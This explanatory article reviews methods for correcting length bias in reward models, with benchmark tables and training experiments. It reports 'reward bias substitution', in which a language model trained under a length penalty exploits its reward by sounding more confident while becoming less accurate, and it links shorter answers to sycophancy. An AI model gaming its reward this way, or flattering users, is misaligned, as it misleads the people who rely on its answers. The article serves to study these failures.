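A ranking only has to be fair to each model on average, but a reward model has to score individual answers. *One Bias After Another* found that DeBERTa did better on school mathematics when the correct solution was verbose, while four newer reward models did better when it was concise. The researchers also tried to correct this difference. A small Llama model wrote correct solutions averaging 171 words and incorrect ones averaging 184, and lengthened the correct ones to an average of 477.

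The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution, before → after | Verbose correct solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
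| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were similar in length. It appeared accurate with verbose solutions only because the longer solution was always the correct one. The other four lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points of accuracy when the correct solution was verbose, so they sometimes preferred a concise incorrect solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and *One Bias After Another* attributes the reversed preference to that curation.

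The test did not include verbose incorrect solutions. DeBERTa would probably have rewarded those too, but the size of that error is unknown. If the rewriting made the solutions worse, some of the drop for the newer models would be justified.

### Removing a direction from the model

The proposed correction changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct ones, then took the difference between the averages. That difference is a direction, p, that distinguishes verbose from concise solutions. With p scaled to length 1, they removed the part of each representation h that lies along it:

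h_new = h − (p · h)p

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the first tracks verbosity, and the score is half the first number plus the second. A concise answer at (1, 4) scores 4.5 and a verbose one at (3, 4) scores 5.5. Removing the verbosity direction sets the first number to 0, so both answers score 4. Real representations have thousands of numbers, and the verbosity direction may also contain information about clarity or errors if the rewrites changed those along with the length.

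The correction nearly closed DeBERTa's gap between concise and verbose solutions and shrank AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap from 25 points to about 6. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by 2.1 points with verbose solutions, a change that was not statistically significant. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark for reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

In another test, a language model wrote 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The correction raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. This gain is small, but the correction avoided the loss of accuracy that length corrections can cause.

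### Corrections that go too far

The simplest correction is to subtract points in proportion to an answer's length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a common version that subtracts one point per 1,000 characters. Suppose a user asks for a long essay, and one answer has the full 6,000 characters while another stops at 3,000. The complete essay loses three more points than the short one, so it keeps the higher score only if it originally led by more than three points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a three-point lead corresponds to winning 95% of comparisons.

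Another correction, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts that trend from the reward. Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the right answer had the plainer style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when it had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction had mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones.

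According to *One Bias After Another*, Bu and colleagues observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that existing methods for removing length bias often overcorrect and lead to poor performance.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can remove the preference for length and still make answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution", in which a language model stops exploiting the corrected bias and exploits a related one instead. Length and confident wording are related because expressing doubt takes extra words. Reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Under a length penalty, a language model that drops such phrases is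 rewarded both for sounding sure and for writing less.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens, and ran each version four times. At the highest penalty, a ten-token expression of doubt lowers the score by 0.8 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
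| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident as it became less accurate, and its confidence became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

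It is less clear that the search for a new source of reward caused the loss of accuracy. A small model may need some of the extra words to work out an answer, and confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. The experiment also used only one language model and one reward model. The side effect still matters for readers, because Steyvers and colleagues found that certainty wording affected people's confidence far more than length did. A wrong answer could therefore be more convincing if it is shorter but sounds surer.

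Length is also related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault by other users. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not (95% interval 109 to 140), after adjustment for the model and the question. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy did not clearly increase in the training experiment.

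Their analysis also applies to rewards from scoring rubrics, which list points an answer should cover. Such a reward could make answers longer even if nobody prefers long text, because an answer that mentions more things has more chances to earn a point. The training experiment used an ordinary reward model, so it did not test this.

### Why standard tests can miss the damage

Most benchmarks for reward models use existing answers, but training leads a language model to write new ones, which also depend on how the model wrote before that training. Suppose two developers use the same corrected reward model. One developer's language model often expresses doubt and can shorten its answers by expressing less of it, while the other's rarely does and has to cut padding instead. Training would then have different results for the two developers, even though the reward model's benchmark score is the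 same.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They construct four cases with identical benchmark data, in which the same correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, shifts the bias or lowers true quality. No score calculated from those data can distinguish the four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. Developers also need to examine the answers the language model produces with the corrected reward.

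Lamparth and colleagues applied the trend-subtraction method to five reward models. Across answers to many different prompts, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than the original one. One model also became 3.6 points less accurate at choosing among solutions to mathematics problems.

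This can happen when prompts that call for long answers tend to get higher scores. Subtracting that pattern from the scores penalizes the longer of two answers to the same question, even if the reward model scored them equally. Training depends on comparisons between answers to the same question.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including Bu and colleagues' paper and *One Bias After Another*, which Lamparth co-wrote. Twelve reported better answers but did not check for enough other biases, and the other 13 did not measure the quality of the new answers. None of the works measured confidence in the new answers.

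### Two methods that edit a finished reward model

Two other methods from 2026 also correct a reward model for several biases at once without retraining it. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the question. They then fix each of these neurons at its median value, whichever answer is being scored. They call this a causal intervention because it estimates how the rewards would compare if the two answers did not differ in these features.

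*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the last step of a reward model, which turns the model's representation of an answer into a score. It first learns how the representation reflects attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, it finds the strongest correction that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a set limit. Given a new set of answers, it applies the corrections for the attributes that most affect their scores, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

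| | Causal intervention | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The activity of fewer than 2% of neurons | The weights of the final scoring step |
| What it holds fixed | All weights, and the same neurons for every dataset | All other weights, but not the choice of corrections |
| What it requires | 500 example pairs and a search over 100 settings | Preference data, rewritten answers and an additional small network |

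Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between long and short answers. The results for FsfairX on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, suggest that it avoids the trade-off mainly because it changes very little.

| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
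| Trend subtraction | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Causal intervention | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

The length penalty lost less than two points on one kind of pair and gained seven on the other, so it gave better results overall for this reward model. For the smaller model that Shinoda and colleagues tested, the penalty and the intervention gave the same overall accuracy, 89.1%.

The intervention's effect can be slight. In one published example, a long answer explains autumn leaves by an invented "autumn hormone", and a short answer gives the true explanation. Before the intervention, FsfairX scored the false answer 0.016 points higher. Afterwards, it scored the true answer 0.063 points higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to only a 52% chance of being preferred.

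Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model on FsfairX's choices. The model's answers averaged 2,368 characters without a correction, 2,345 with the intervention and 1,881 with the length penalty. The intervention gave a higher ordinary AlpacaEval win rate (51.2%, against 46.9% with the penalty), but the penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate (44.0% against 39.5%). Which correction looks better therefore depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers counts as bias.

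BiasReducer had larger effects. Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models, and the version with several corrections raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with the voters' choice, it raised average accuracy by 18 points, from about 33% to 51%. Before the correction, the reward models usually scored the answer favored by style above the one voters chose. Afterward, their accuracy was about chance. Further training on data designed to reduce bias, the stronger of two alternatives in the study, raised accuracy on these votes by only about five points.

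Both tests concentrate on cases where style is misleading, so they favour any method that reduces the weight of style. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection in ordinary cases, but it applies to the data used to build the corrections, and new answers may differ from that data.

Liu and colleagues also used one corrected reward model to train two small language models and to pick among their answers. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found less unnecessary text and sycophancy, and about the same quality. This test is closer than a benchmark score to the check Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because it examines new answers for more than one bias. However, a language model's rating of quality is weaker evidence than a count of correct answers, such as the trivia results that showed the harm from the length penalty.
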